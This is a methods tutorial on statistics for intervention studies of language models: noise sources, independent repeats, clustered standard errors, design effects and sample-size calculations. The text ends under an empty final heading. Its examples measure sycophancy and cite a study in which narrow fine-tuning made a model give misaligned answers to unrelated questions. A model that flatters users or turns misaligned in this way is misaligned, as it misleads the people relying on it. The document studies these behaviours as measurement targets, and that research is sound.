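# Statistics for claims about interventions on language models: independent repeats, confidence intervals and correction for multiple comparisons

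## Interventions on a language model and the noise in their measured effects

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, the network passes long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, determine what each layer does to the activations. Researchers can intervene on the model by changing its activations while it runs, switching off a component or altering its weights. They then check whether the model behaves differently. Some researchers intervene to find out which parts of a network produce a behaviour, and others to control the behaviour, for instance to make a model less likely to flatter its users.

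Both kinds of work lead to a claim that an intervention changed a model's behaviour. The evidence is a limited number of outputs, which also vary for other reasons. Statistics can help researchers judge whether the change is larger than that variation alone would be likely to produce. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, observes that researchers usually report a single number from such experiments without stating its uncertainty, even when they watched the results come in and adjusted the test as they went.

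### The main interventions

A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations of a layer while the model generates text. A common method, contrastive activation addition, starts from pairs of prompts that differ only in the final answer, where one answer shows the behaviour and the other does not. The researcher records the activations for both, subtracts one from the other and averages the differences over all pairs to get the vector *s*. Steering then replaces each activation *a* with *a* + λ*s*, where λ sets the strength and its sign sets the direction. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built such vectors for 36 behaviours of the model Llama 2-7B-Chat, by default from 250 pairs each. Strengths do not carry over from one model to another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports steering against sycophancy with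 a coefficient of −2000 on a Gemma model and −200 on a Qwen model, although the vectors had the same length.

Ablation removes a component's contribution, most simply by setting its output to zero. The researcher then looks at what the model no longer does.

Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. In a standard test, the small model GPT-2 should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The researcher runs this clean prompt and a corrupted version that no longer favours "Mary". They then copy selected activations from the clean run into the corrupted one and measure how much of the preference for "Mary" returns. Asiaee scores this recovery from 0 (none of the clean behaviour is restored) to 1 (all of it is).

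Other researchers edit the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is a feature, and many features respond to a recognisable topic or pattern of text. To edit a feature, a researcher sets its coefficient to zero or another chosen value, converts the result back into an activation vector and runs the rest of the model from there.

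Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on chosen examples. The resulting model depends on the whole training run, including anything that happened in it by chance.

### The effect as a difference of averages

The effect of an intervention is the average outcome with the intervention minus the average outcome without it, over a stated population of prompts:

effect = average of *Y*(prompt, with intervention) − average of *Y*(prompt, without intervention)

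The outcome *Y* might be binary, with 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, or continuous. Braun uses a continuous outcome, the gap between the model's raw scores for two possible answer tokens, and subtracts the unsteered gap from the steered gap on each prompt.

A claim about an intervention should state the population it covers, because the measured effect depends on that population. A vector that reduces flattery about poems may do nothing when a user insists on a wrong sum. Asiaee makes the same point about interventions, which also form a population when a study tests many of them. One of his experiments compared a small image classifier with a compressed version of it while swapping internal values between images. When each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed in 98.4% of trials. At a 50% chance, they agreed in 55.9%. Both figures are correct, but readers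 can't interpret either one without knowing the swap rate.

An average can also hide effects in opposite directions, so Braun reports both the mean and the share of prompts on which steering pushed the model the wrong way.

In an invented example, a researcher wants to reduce sycophantic answers, which agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. She fits a steering vector and tries it at 12 layers and 5 strengths, for 60 configurations. She screens each configuration on 40 prompts with one generation per prompt, which gives 2,400 steered answers, and an automated judge marks each answer as good or bad. Without steering, half of the model's answers are good. This design is ordinary. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes a sweep over layers in three models that selected layers 15, 13 and 12, and every steering result it gives for open-ended answers uses 20 prompts.

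### Where the noise comes from

According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, the results of any test of a language model vary with sampling methods, hardware, the environment in which the system acts and the evaluation procedure. In an intervention study, randomness in making the intervention adds further variation.

The choice of prompts adds noise even when nothing else varies, because the prompts are a sample from the larger pool of questions the researcher cares about. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models with perfectly repeatable answers that get 50 and 52 of 100 true-or-false questions right. With a different random sample of 100 questions, each count would typically change by about 5, so the gap of 2 could easily be due to chance.

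Sampled generations add a second layer of variation, since a model usually picks each token at random from a probability distribution and can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Wang splits the total variance of a score into two parts:

total variance = variance between prompts' average scores + average variance within a prompt

Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions and found that results typically vary more within a prompt than between prompts. The balance depends on the sampling settings, however. On a coding benchmark, the larger source of variation shifted from differences between questions to generation noise as sampling became more random, while the total stayed about the same. Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, so the split may be different for a behavior like sycophancy.

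Researchers sometimes try to remove generation noise by making the model always take its most probable token, but the hardware can still change the answer. Computers round numbers, and with rounding (*a* + *b*) + *c* need not equal *a* + (*b* + *c*). *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the number of requests a server processes together, called the batch size, affects the order in which the chips add numbers, and that the small discrepancies eventually change which token comes out. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in this supposedly deterministic mode on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which writes much shorter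 answers, the standard deviation was 1.92 points. With 32-bit arithmetic both figures fell to zero. A researcher who runs the steered model on one machine and the unsteered model on another may therefore mistake a difference between the machines for part of the steering effect.

A steering vector depends on the examples used to fit it. Braun drew random subsets of the training pairs, 25 times at each size, and compared each resulting vector with one fitted on 500 pairs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For most behaviours, the similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. *CircuitSteer* (2026) also reports how redrawing the examples affected behaviour. Across two draws, the sycophancy vectors had a similarity of 0.969, and the reduction in sycophancy was 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.003. That is reassuring for this method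 on this model, but two draws are too few to estimate the spread reliably. A different direction also doesn't always mean a different effect, since Braun found that vectors fitted on differently worded prompts pointed in distinct directions but steered about equally well.

Training seeds, the random starting points of a training run, matter most for work on sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in the seed. When they trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that, on average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. These results do not contradict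 each other, because the studies used different models, dictionary sizes and matching rules. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features, those that fail to reappear in other runs, matter less. Masking them barely changed the model's predictions, even when the researchers masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones. An edit to a single unstable feature is still hard to repeat, because another autoencoder may lack that feature. The language model has a training seed too, so a finding from one trained model is mainly evidence about that model.

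The last source of noise is the automated judge, usually another language model that grades the answers. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), three judges graded 141 answers to safety prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall result, their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%, and the wording of the grading prompt for less than 0.5%. Judges can also change during a study. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that in essay grading, an upgrade within one model family moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. Averaging repeated calls to a judge made its scores steadier but not more accurate.

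A judge's general harshness biases a measured effect less than a single score, because an effect is a difference between scores and much of the harshness cancels. The bias doesn't cancel when the judge's scores depend on something that steering changes by accident. For example, strong steering can degrade the text, and a judge that marks down clumsy prose or scores bluntness as honesty will then show an apparent change in sycophancy.

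### What a single run can and cannot reveal

A single run shows how much the scores vary from prompt to prompt, but that variation doesn't reflect anything that stays the same for all the prompts.

| Source of noise | What a repeat would draw afresh | What one run with one generation per prompt reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | A new set of prompts | Part of the spread, mixed with generation noise |
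| Generations | New answers to the same prompts | Part of the spread, mixed with prompt noise |
| Hardware | Another chip type or batch size | Changes that hit prompts separately add to the spread; a shift common to all prompts stays hidden |
| Fitted vector | New training pairs or a new seed | Nothing |
| Training seed | A newly trained model or autoencoder | Nothing |
| Judge | Another judge or version | Scattered errors add to the spread; a shared leaning stays hidden |

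In the invented example, one run cannot separate the first two rows. The unsteered model answers well half the time. It may always answer the same half of the prompts well and always fail the other half, or it may have a 50% chance of answering each prompt well. In either case, one answer to each of 40 prompts gives roughly 20 good and 20 bad. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher has to run the same 40 prompts again. The score stays exactly the same in the first case and typically moves by several answers in the second.

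Wang points out that rerunning the same prompts measures generation noise but not prompt noise. In the first case above, ten reruns would agree perfectly, and the researcher might conclude that the score was exact, even though a new set of prompts could easily have moved it by 8 percentage points. Counting the ten reruns as 400 separate prompts would be pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating related measurements as independent.

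Adding test items does not reduce the error that comes from the choice of judge and prompt wording. In Messing's simulations, ordinary 95% intervals narrowed as the number of test items grew, but this error did not shrink, so the intervals contained the true value less and less often.

### Null hypothesis, p-value, standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose one of the 60 invented configurations gives 26 good answers out of 40, or 65%. For simplicity, we treat the unsteered rate of 50% as exactly known, so the estimated effect is 15 percentage points.

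The null hypothesis is the assumption of no effect, which here means that each steered answer still has an even chance of being good. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Forty tosses of a fair coin give 26 or more heads 4.0% of the time. A researcher who would also have treated a drop to 14 or fewer as a sign of an effect has to count both tails, which gives a p-value of 0.08. By convention, many researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is at most 0.05.

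Braun warns that a p-value does not give the probability that the null hypothesis is true, although people often read a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance. The p-value is calculated by assuming that the vector has no effect, so it cannot give the probability of that assumption. That probability depends partly on how often vectors of this kind have any effect, and the 40 answers contain no information about that.

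The standard error describes how much an average would typically move if the researcher repeated the study with a fresh sample. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent answers, it is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 7.5 percentage points for 26 out of 40. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends reporting it with every score and gives the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, which is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In the example, the interval runs from 50.2% to 79.8%. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals built this way should contain the true value.

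That guarantee relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent observations approximately follow a bell curve. With only 40 observations, the approximation is inaccurate enough that the interval just excludes 50%, while the exact two-sided p-value of 0.08 does not rule out 50%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against relying on such intervals with fewer than a few hundred data points.

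*Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that AI laboratories commonly draw error bars of ±1 standard error, and that readers often mistake a gap between two bars for proof of a real difference. Even when the normal approximation holds, a bar of that length contains the true value only about 68% of the time. For the invented configuration, the bar would run from 57.5% to 72.5% and seem to be comfortably above 50%.

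Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Suppose the configuration raises the rate of good answers from 50% to 65%. With 40 prompts, the improvement is significant in a two-sided exact test at the 0.05 level only if at least 27 answers are good. The researcher would get that many 44% of the time, so her screen would miss the improvement 56% of the time.

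These figures apply to one configuration that she picked before seeing any results. If she instead picked the best of 60 afterwards, its score would look better than it is. The figures also don't show whether a random vector of the same strength would have done as well. They are calculated as if the 40 answers were independent, which is wrong if several prompts reword the same question. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports finding no earlier study, among those it reviews on steering and sycophancy, that checked its steering against a behavioural test with statistics grouped by question.

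## What counts as an independent repeat

Two observations are independent if learning one gives no information about the other. Answers to forty unrelated questions are close to independent, but forty answers to the same question are not, because a model that answers it well once will probably do so again. The formulas for standard errors and p-values depend on the number of independent observations. Counting each of those forty repeated answers as independent usually makes the confidence interval too narrow and the p-value too small.

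*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) gives an extreme example from engineering. A student simulates a computer network, records the delays of a million data packets and calculates a tiny standard error from *n* = 1,000,000. All the packets came from one run, with one network layout and one random seed, so the student has observed a single experimental unit a million times. Krishnamachari's rule is to find the level at which the experiment independently redraws its conditions and use that level as the unit of analysis.

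### From tokens to trained models

Data from an intervention study have several levels. A response contains many tokens, a prompt can have many responses, and several prompts can belong to one family, such as five wordings of the same question. The study usually uses only one fitted vector and one trained model.

Tokens from the same response have a lot in common. In one test, a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-1.5B, answered 50 exam questions, generating more than 10,000 tokens. A simple classifier then predicted which response each token came from, using only that token's layer 10 activations. It was right for over 90% of held-out tokens, compared with 2% for random guessing.

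A researcher might train a classifier to predict, from a single token's activations, whether the model's final answer will be correct. If she splits the tokens at random into training and test sets, most responses will have tokens in both. The classifier can then score well by recognising the response and reproducing its label, without learning anything about correctness. She can avoid this by putting all the tokens from a response in the same set.

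Responses to the same prompt share its difficulty, and prompts in the same family share a topic. Each response belongs to only one prompt, but a researcher can test every fitted vector on every prompt. The results are then grouped by vector as well as by prompt, and results for the same vector share its training pairs.

### The claim determines the unit

What counts as an independent repeat depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. The study has to vary everything the claim is meant to generalise across.

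| Claim | What the study must draw afresh | What can stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| This released vector reduces sycophancy in this model | Prompts | The vector and the model |
| This method of fitting vectors reduces sycophancy in this model | Training pairs and fitted vectors, as well as prompts | The model |
| The method works on models trained in this way | Training seeds, as well as vectors and prompts | The training recipe |

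In the invented example, suppose the researcher has released one vector and fits four more by the same method, each from new training pairs. She tests each of the five on its own set of 400 new prompts. The released vector has an effect of 18 percentage points, and the other four have effects of 2, 20, 5 and 10 points. Each effect has a standard error of 3 points, which comes from the choice of prompts and the randomness of the generations.

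For a claim about the released vector, the 95% interval runs from about 12 to 24 points, and the other four vectors are irrelevant. The average effect across all five vectors is 11 points. Pooling all 2,000 prompts gives a standard error of 1.3 points and an interval from 8.4 to 13.6, but that interval describes the average of these five vectors. For a claim about the method, she has to treat the five effects as five observations, which gives a standard error of 3.5 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is too small for so few observations, and Krishnamachari recommends taking it from Student's *t* distribution. For five observations it is 2.78, and the interval runs from 1.2 to 20.8 points.

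Real vectors may vary much less than this, as the two draws in *CircuitSteer* did, but researchers can only find out by refitting.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, explicitly chose the prompt cluster as the unit of inference, because generations from one prompt are correlated. After fine-tuning on narrow bad advice, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions in 27.7% of 2,100 generations. The rate fell to zero when Nadaf removed a small set of directions from the activations throughout the training. Clustering by prompt gave a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6% for the 27.7% rate. The formula for independent answers would have given 25.8% to 29.6%, an interval less than a third as wide.

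Those generations came from 83 prompt clusters but only 3 training seeds, so they are better evidence about new prompts than about new training runs. Nadaf also points out that all the measurements come from one model.

### The design effect

The cost of clustering has a simple formula when all clusters have the same size. Suppose a study has *k* prompts with *m* answers each. Every answer has variance σ², any two answers to the same prompt have correlation *r*, and answers to different prompts are independent. The sum of one prompt's answers has variance *m*σ² from the answers individually, plus *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² because they tend to move together. Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of that prompt's average:

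variance of one prompt's average = (σ²/*m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Averaging over the *k* prompts divides this by *k*. If all the answers were independent, the variance would be σ²/(*km*), so the clustering multiplies it by the term in square brackets:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, prove the same result for groups of runs that share a random seed.

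If a study has 100 prompts with 10 generations each, and the correlation between generations from the same prompt is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. The 1,000 generations then carry as much information as about 270 independent ones. The true standard error is √3.7, or about 1.9, times the one from the ordinary formula, which treats all 1,000 generations as independent.

*r* is the variance between prompts' average scores divided by the total variance, and both come from Wang's split of the variance in the previous section. If the unsteered model always answers the same half of the prompts well, *r* is 1, and ten runs of 40 prompts count as 40 independent observations. If it has a 50% chance of answering each prompt well, *r* is 0, and the same runs count as 400. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an intermediate case in which the chance of a correct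 answer is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance is then 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them, so *r* is one third.

Each additional generation per prompt adds less information. With 100 prompts and *r* = 0.3, even an unlimited number of generations would be equivalent to only about 333 independent answers (100/0.3). Twenty generations per prompt, or 2,000 in total, would be equivalent to about 300. The same total spread over 200 prompts, with ten generations each, would be equivalent to about 540. A later section explains how to use this trade-off in a power calculation to choose the number of prompts and generations.

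The same formula applies to families of prompts. Suppose the 40 prompts in the invented screen are really 8 questions in 5 wordings each, and answers to different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 3, so the 40 answers give about as much information as 13 independent answers. For the configuration with 26 good answers, the interval widens from 50.2%–79.8% to roughly 39%–91%.

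For an effect, the relevant correlation is between paired differences, not raw scores. If some prompts are hard with and without steering, subtracting one score from the other cancels that difficulty. The differences remain correlated only if the vector works better on some prompts than on others. The design effect can therefore be much smaller for a difference than for a score.

### Clustered standard errors

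In practice clusters differ in size and nobody knows *r* beforehand. Miller recommends a clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that estimates the dependence from the data. For *n* scores with average *s̄*, where *i* and *j* stand for two different answers in the same cluster:

clustered SE = √[SE² + (1/*n*²) × sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. A product is positive when both scores are above the average or both are below it. If scores in a cluster tend to be similar, the sum is positive and the formula gives a standard error larger than SE. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the result is close to SE.

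Miller applied both formulas to results from Anthropic's models on three tests. DROP and RACE-H have several questions about each reading passage. MGSM has 250 math problems, each in ten languages. The last column below is the number of questions divided by the square of the ratio.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered SE ÷ ordinary SE | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
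| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | About 1,000 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | About 2,900 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | About 700 |

DROP has almost three times as many questions as RACE-H but gives only about a third as much independent information. For MGSM, the ratio implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem in different languages, so the values *m* = 10 and *r* = 0.3 used above are realistic for at least one well-known test.

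For an intervention, the researcher applies the method to paired differences. If *d* is the difference on one prompt and *d̄* the average difference, she adds up *d* − *d̄* within each cluster to get a total *D* for that cluster. Miller's paired formula then amounts to:

clustered SE of the effect = (1/*n*) × √(sum of *D*² over clusters)

Suppose five wordings of a question all show the same deviation from the average. Their total is five times that deviation, so the square of the total is 25 times the square of one deviation. Five unrelated deviations of the same typical size would partly cancel, and the square of their total would average only five times the typical squared deviation.

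The formula estimates the variation between clusters from those clusters alone, so it needs a reasonable number of them. Chen and colleagues warn that a clustered interval based on three clusters is unreliable.

### Repeats that were not independent

Changing the random seed does not guarantee a new observation. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) compared two ways of scheduling the actions of an automated security scanner to see which led to less repetition. The pilot used four target websites and three seeds per target, for 12 paired comparisons. Three were ties, and the new scheduler did better in the other nine. If neither scheduler were better, the probability of all nine favouring the new one would be 1/2⁹, for a one-sided p-value of 0.002.

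On three of the four targets, however, all three seeds gave identical results. One of these targets produced the three ties, and the other two produced six of the nine wins. Counting each set of identical results once leaves five wins and a p-value of 1/2⁵, or 0.031. Counting each target once leaves three wins and a p-value of 1/2³, or 0.125.

Moutesidis had planned to use the seed as the unit of the test, but reported all three figures and used the target from then on. A later run used new targets, chosen because the scanner was likely to use its whole budget of actions on them. The scheduler did better on six and tied on two (p = 0.016). The pilot's effect may well have been real, but the pilot was much weaker evidence for it than a p-value of 0.002 suggests.

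If a language model always takes its most probable token, on fixed hardware and at a fixed batch size, running it again with a new sampling seed reproduces the previous answer, so the new run is not an independent repeat.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found that runs in their own experiment shared a random seed. They saved the state of a test environment for AI agents partway through a task, restored it and checked whether it continued as the original run had. A fixed script, not a language model, chose the actions, and the randomness came from tools that sometimes failed. The 24 saved states covered six task domains with four set-ups each. Every process started from the same seed, so the six domains in a set-up had the same random failures, and the 24 states contained only four distinct realisations of the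 original run.

With a failure rate of 5%, the restored run diverged from the original in 18 of the 24 states, which is the count three diverging realisations would produce if each appeared six times. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a separate seed for each state, the count fell to 9. At a failure rate of 20%, the same change reduced it from 24 to 20. Under both arrangements, five copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, even where they differed from the original. They agreed because they shared a seed, so their agreement was not evidence of a faithful restoration.

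Using the same seed for the steered and unsteered runs of one comparison pairs them, which can reduce noise. The seed then has to change from one comparison to the next.

Analysts can also count one trained model twice by measuring it in two ways. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) includes such an analysis as a warning. It treats 90 paired comparisons as independent, although they include two readings of each trained run, and so overstates the effective sample size about tenfold. The average difference is statistically significant in that analysis but not when the calculation uses the proper unit.

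Dependence between runs that share a seed may not show up in a small study. Chen and colleagues studied language models that store their own answers and consult them later, and measured how far false records took over the store. Each seed determined the topic and the initial falsehood, and five models ran on every seed. With three seeds, differences between seeds accounted for 2.0% of the variance and differences between models for 94.4%. With nine seeds, the shares were 68.8% and 14.2%. All five models ended up with contaminated stores on four of the nine topics and mostly clean stores on the other five. The correlation within a seed was 0.69, which gives a design effect of about 3.75, so the 45 runs carried about as much information as 12 independent runs.

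Treating the runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.056 for the overall level of contamination, when the correct value was 0.105. For differences between treatments on the same seeds, it gave 0.037, close to the correct 0.034, because the topic affected both sides of each comparison and its effect largely cancelled. In later experiments with 44 seeds, the design effect was about 3.6 for levels and between 1.14 and 1.47 for paired differences. Chen and colleagues conclude that they should have spent their budget on more seeds instead of more models.

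### Averaging, resampling and mixed models

The simplest remedy is to average within each unit and then analyse the averages. If the researcher in the invented example runs each of her 40 prompts ten times with steering and ten times without, she calculates the difference between the two averages for each prompt and has 40 observations. Krishnamachari recommends starting this way. The extra generations make each prompt's difference more precise.

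Averaging also protects against misleading results from pooled data. Suppose a researcher has 20 responses with 10,000 data points each and wants to know whether two measurements rise and fall together. The correlation is positive within 11 responses and equally strong but negative within the other 9. A fair coin gives at least 11 heads in 20 tosses 41% of the time, so this split is no evidence of a general relationship. Pooling the data gives 110,000 points from responses with a positive correlation and 90,000 from responses with a negative one. Treating each point as an independent vote would put the majority about 45 standard errors from an even split. Calculating one correlation per response avoids this error and can still detect a real pattern. If 18 of the 20 correlations were positive, the two-sided p-value would be 0.0004.

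When units have different numbers of observations, averaging within each unit first changes how much each unit counts in the result. Nadaf's main comparisons used 50 generations for each of 8 standard questions and 4 for each question in a wider set. With 75 questions in the wider set, the 8 standard ones supply 400 of every 700 generations, so they carry more than half the weight in a pooled rate but less than a tenth in an average over questions. Researchers can reasonably report either, provided they say which.

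A second remedy is to resample whole units. The cluster bootstrap, which a later section explains, draws prompts or families at random with replacement, along with all their answers. This preserves the dependence within each unit and works for statistics that have no simple standard-error formula.

The third is a mixed model, a regression that estimates the variation at several levels together. For a study that tests every vector on every prompt, a basic version is:

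difference = average effect + deviation of this prompt + deviation of this vector + remaining noise

The model estimates a separate variance for each of the last three terms. It can handle unequal numbers of observations and the overlapping groups that arise when several vectors are tested on the same prompts. But it relies on more assumptions, usually including normally distributed deviations, and it estimates the variance between vectors poorly if the study has only a few vectors.

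All three remedies can only use variation that the study contains, so a researcher who fitted one vector should limit her claim to that vector. The 60 configurations in the invented screen don't solve this problem either, because they share the same 40 prompts and possibly the same training pairs. If six neighbouring layers all seem to work, one lucky set of prompts could explain all six.

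## How many prompts and repeats are enough

A researcher with a fixed budget can spend it on more prompts, more generations per prompt or more fitted vectors. Each reduces a different part of the error, so the best choice depends on which part is largest.

### The variance of a paired effect

Suppose she tests *n* unrelated prompts, with *K* generations per prompt with steering and *K* without. For each prompt, she subtracts the average unsteered score from the average steered score. These differences vary for two reasons. The true effect of the vector is larger on some prompts than on others, with a standard deviation of *w*. The generations also vary by chance. If one generation has variance *s*², the average of *K* has variance *s*²/*K*, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2*s*²/*K*. Averaging over the prompts divides both parts by *n*:

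variance of the effect = *w*²/*n* + 2*s*²/(*nK*)

More generations reduce only the part that contains *K*. Another sample of prompts would still have a different average effect, so only more prompts can reduce *w*²/*n*.

In the invented example, *w* is 0.2, or 20 percentage points, and *s*² is 0.25. This is the highest possible variance for a score of 0 or 1, and it occurs when both scores are equally likely for every answer.

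| Prompts | Generations per prompt, in each condition | Total generations per condition | Standard error of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 3.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 2.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 2.3 points |

Going from 10 to 100 generations per prompt takes ten times as much compute and reduces the standard error by less than a point. Even unlimited generations would bring it down to 2.0. With 1,000 generations per condition, 1,000 prompts answered once give a smaller standard error than 100 prompts answered ten times.

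New prompts can be expensive to write and check, however. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived the best number of repeats for a single score when each new problem has a cost. The same calculation for a paired effect gives:

best *K* = (*s*/*w*) × √(cost of one prompt ÷ cost of one generation)

With the values above, ten generations per prompt are best if a prompt costs as much as 16 generations. If prompts are free, one generation per prompt is best.

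Zhou and colleagues found that repeats did little to narrow the confidence intervals of single scores. They ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and estimated that unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. Repeats had little generation noise to reduce because, on average, a model's five runs all passed or all failed on about 80% of the problems.

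Repeats usually help more when estimating a difference than a single score, because subtraction cancels much of the variation in difficulty between problems. Wang gives typical figures for comparing two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, a difference must be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired analysis and 8 points in a paired one. Pairing and averaging over many answers reduce this to between 2 and 4 points. An intervention effect is also a difference, so these figures are a better guide than the ones for single scores.

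### Calculating the sample size

To be significant at the two-sided 5% level, an estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold, because a normally distributed estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its true value 20% of the time. The study can therefore reliably detect an effect of about 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of prompts gives a special case of Miller's formula, where *δ* is the effect to be detected and 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding:

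*n* = 7.85 × (*w*² + 2*s*²/*K*) / *δ*²

Detecting a 5-point effect in the invented example takes 283 prompts with ten generations each, or 1,696 prompts with one each. The design with fewer prompts needs more generations in total, 2,830 per condition instead of 1,696. Halving the effect quadruples the number of prompts needed. If the prompts come in related families, that number must also be multiplied by the design effect.

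The invented screen had 40 prompts with one generation each, which gives a standard error of 11.6 points. It can reliably detect only effects of about 33 points or more, and its power for a 15-point effect is about 25%. The earlier figure of 44% was calculated as if the unsteered rate were known exactly, which left out the noise from the 40 unsteered answers. At such low power, significant results also tend to overstate the effect, as a later section explains.

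All 60 configurations share the same unsteered baseline, so the researcher can improve the screen by running that baseline ten times per prompt and reusing the results. This takes only 360 extra generations, compared with the 2,400 she already needs for steered answers. The standard error for every configuration falls to 8.9 points, and the power to detect a 15-point effect rises to about 39%. Any remaining error in the baseline shifts all 60 estimates together.

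Miller suggests that new evaluations of language models should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The correct number is 727, because the example's assumptions imply a variance of 1/12 for the true differences between models, not the 1/9 he uses. This arithmetic slip doesn't affect the formula, which, like the other calculations here, assumes a large sample. With very few prompts, some statistical tests, including the Wilcoxon test in the next section, cannot reach significance however large the effect is.

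### Measured variation between runs

Published repeat runs give a rough idea of *s*². If only the generations change from one run to the next, the variance of the overall score is *s*² divided by the number of answers in a run.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran AI agents ten times each on the 500 software tasks of SWE-bench Verified. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, used three runs per test. Almost 90% of its results varied by less than a point, but the scores on one set of 100 questions varied much more. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports three runs on 30 competition mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem in each run. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

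| Evaluation | Answers per run | Standard deviation between runs | Implied *s*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 500 | 0.7 to 1.8 points | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Most variable test in *Jais 3* | 100 | 3.1 points on average | 0.10 |
| Competition mathematics (*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*) | 960 | 0.7 to 1.2 points | 0.05 to 0.14 |

These values are mostly around 0.1, well below the worst case of 0.25. With *s*² = 0.1 and *w* still at 0.2, detecting a 5-point effect takes 754 prompts with one generation each, or 189 with ten. But all three rows come from tests of ability, and the values for sycophancy may be different.

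A standard deviation from three runs is also very imprecise. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the true value runs from about half to six times the estimate. Wang recommends calculating the variance within each question and averaging over the questions, instead of comparing overall scores. In his simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of this estimate was about 500 times smaller.

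The researcher can therefore estimate *s*² from a small pilot, and Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs. Estimating *w* also requires subtracting generation noise, because that noise adds to the variation in observed differences between prompts. Suppose *s*² is 0.25 and the observed differences have a variance of 0.14 with five generations per condition. Generation noise accounts for 2 × 0.25/5 = 0.10 of that variance, which leaves 0.04 for *w*². In Wang's test without this correction, estimates based on five answers per question were off by about 70%, even with 2,000 questions.

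### Recommended numbers of repeats

Bjarnason and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of runs. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point difference between two agents takes 9 runs of each, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. Each run covers the whole benchmark, and the results only show which agent is better on those 500 tasks. If *w* is 0.2, the choice of tasks alone contributes a standard error of 0.9 points. Even with unlimited runs, one could then reliably detect only differences of about 2.5 points or more on software tasks in general.

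Small tests need more repeats than large ones. In autumn 2025, the company Artificial Analysis was running a 30-question mathematics test ten times but a test with over 12,000 questions only once, according to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026).

For automated judges, *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) gives five repeat judgements as a practical minimum when judging is the main expense. Repeat judgements can't replace new generations or new prompts.

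### Refitted vectors and retrained models

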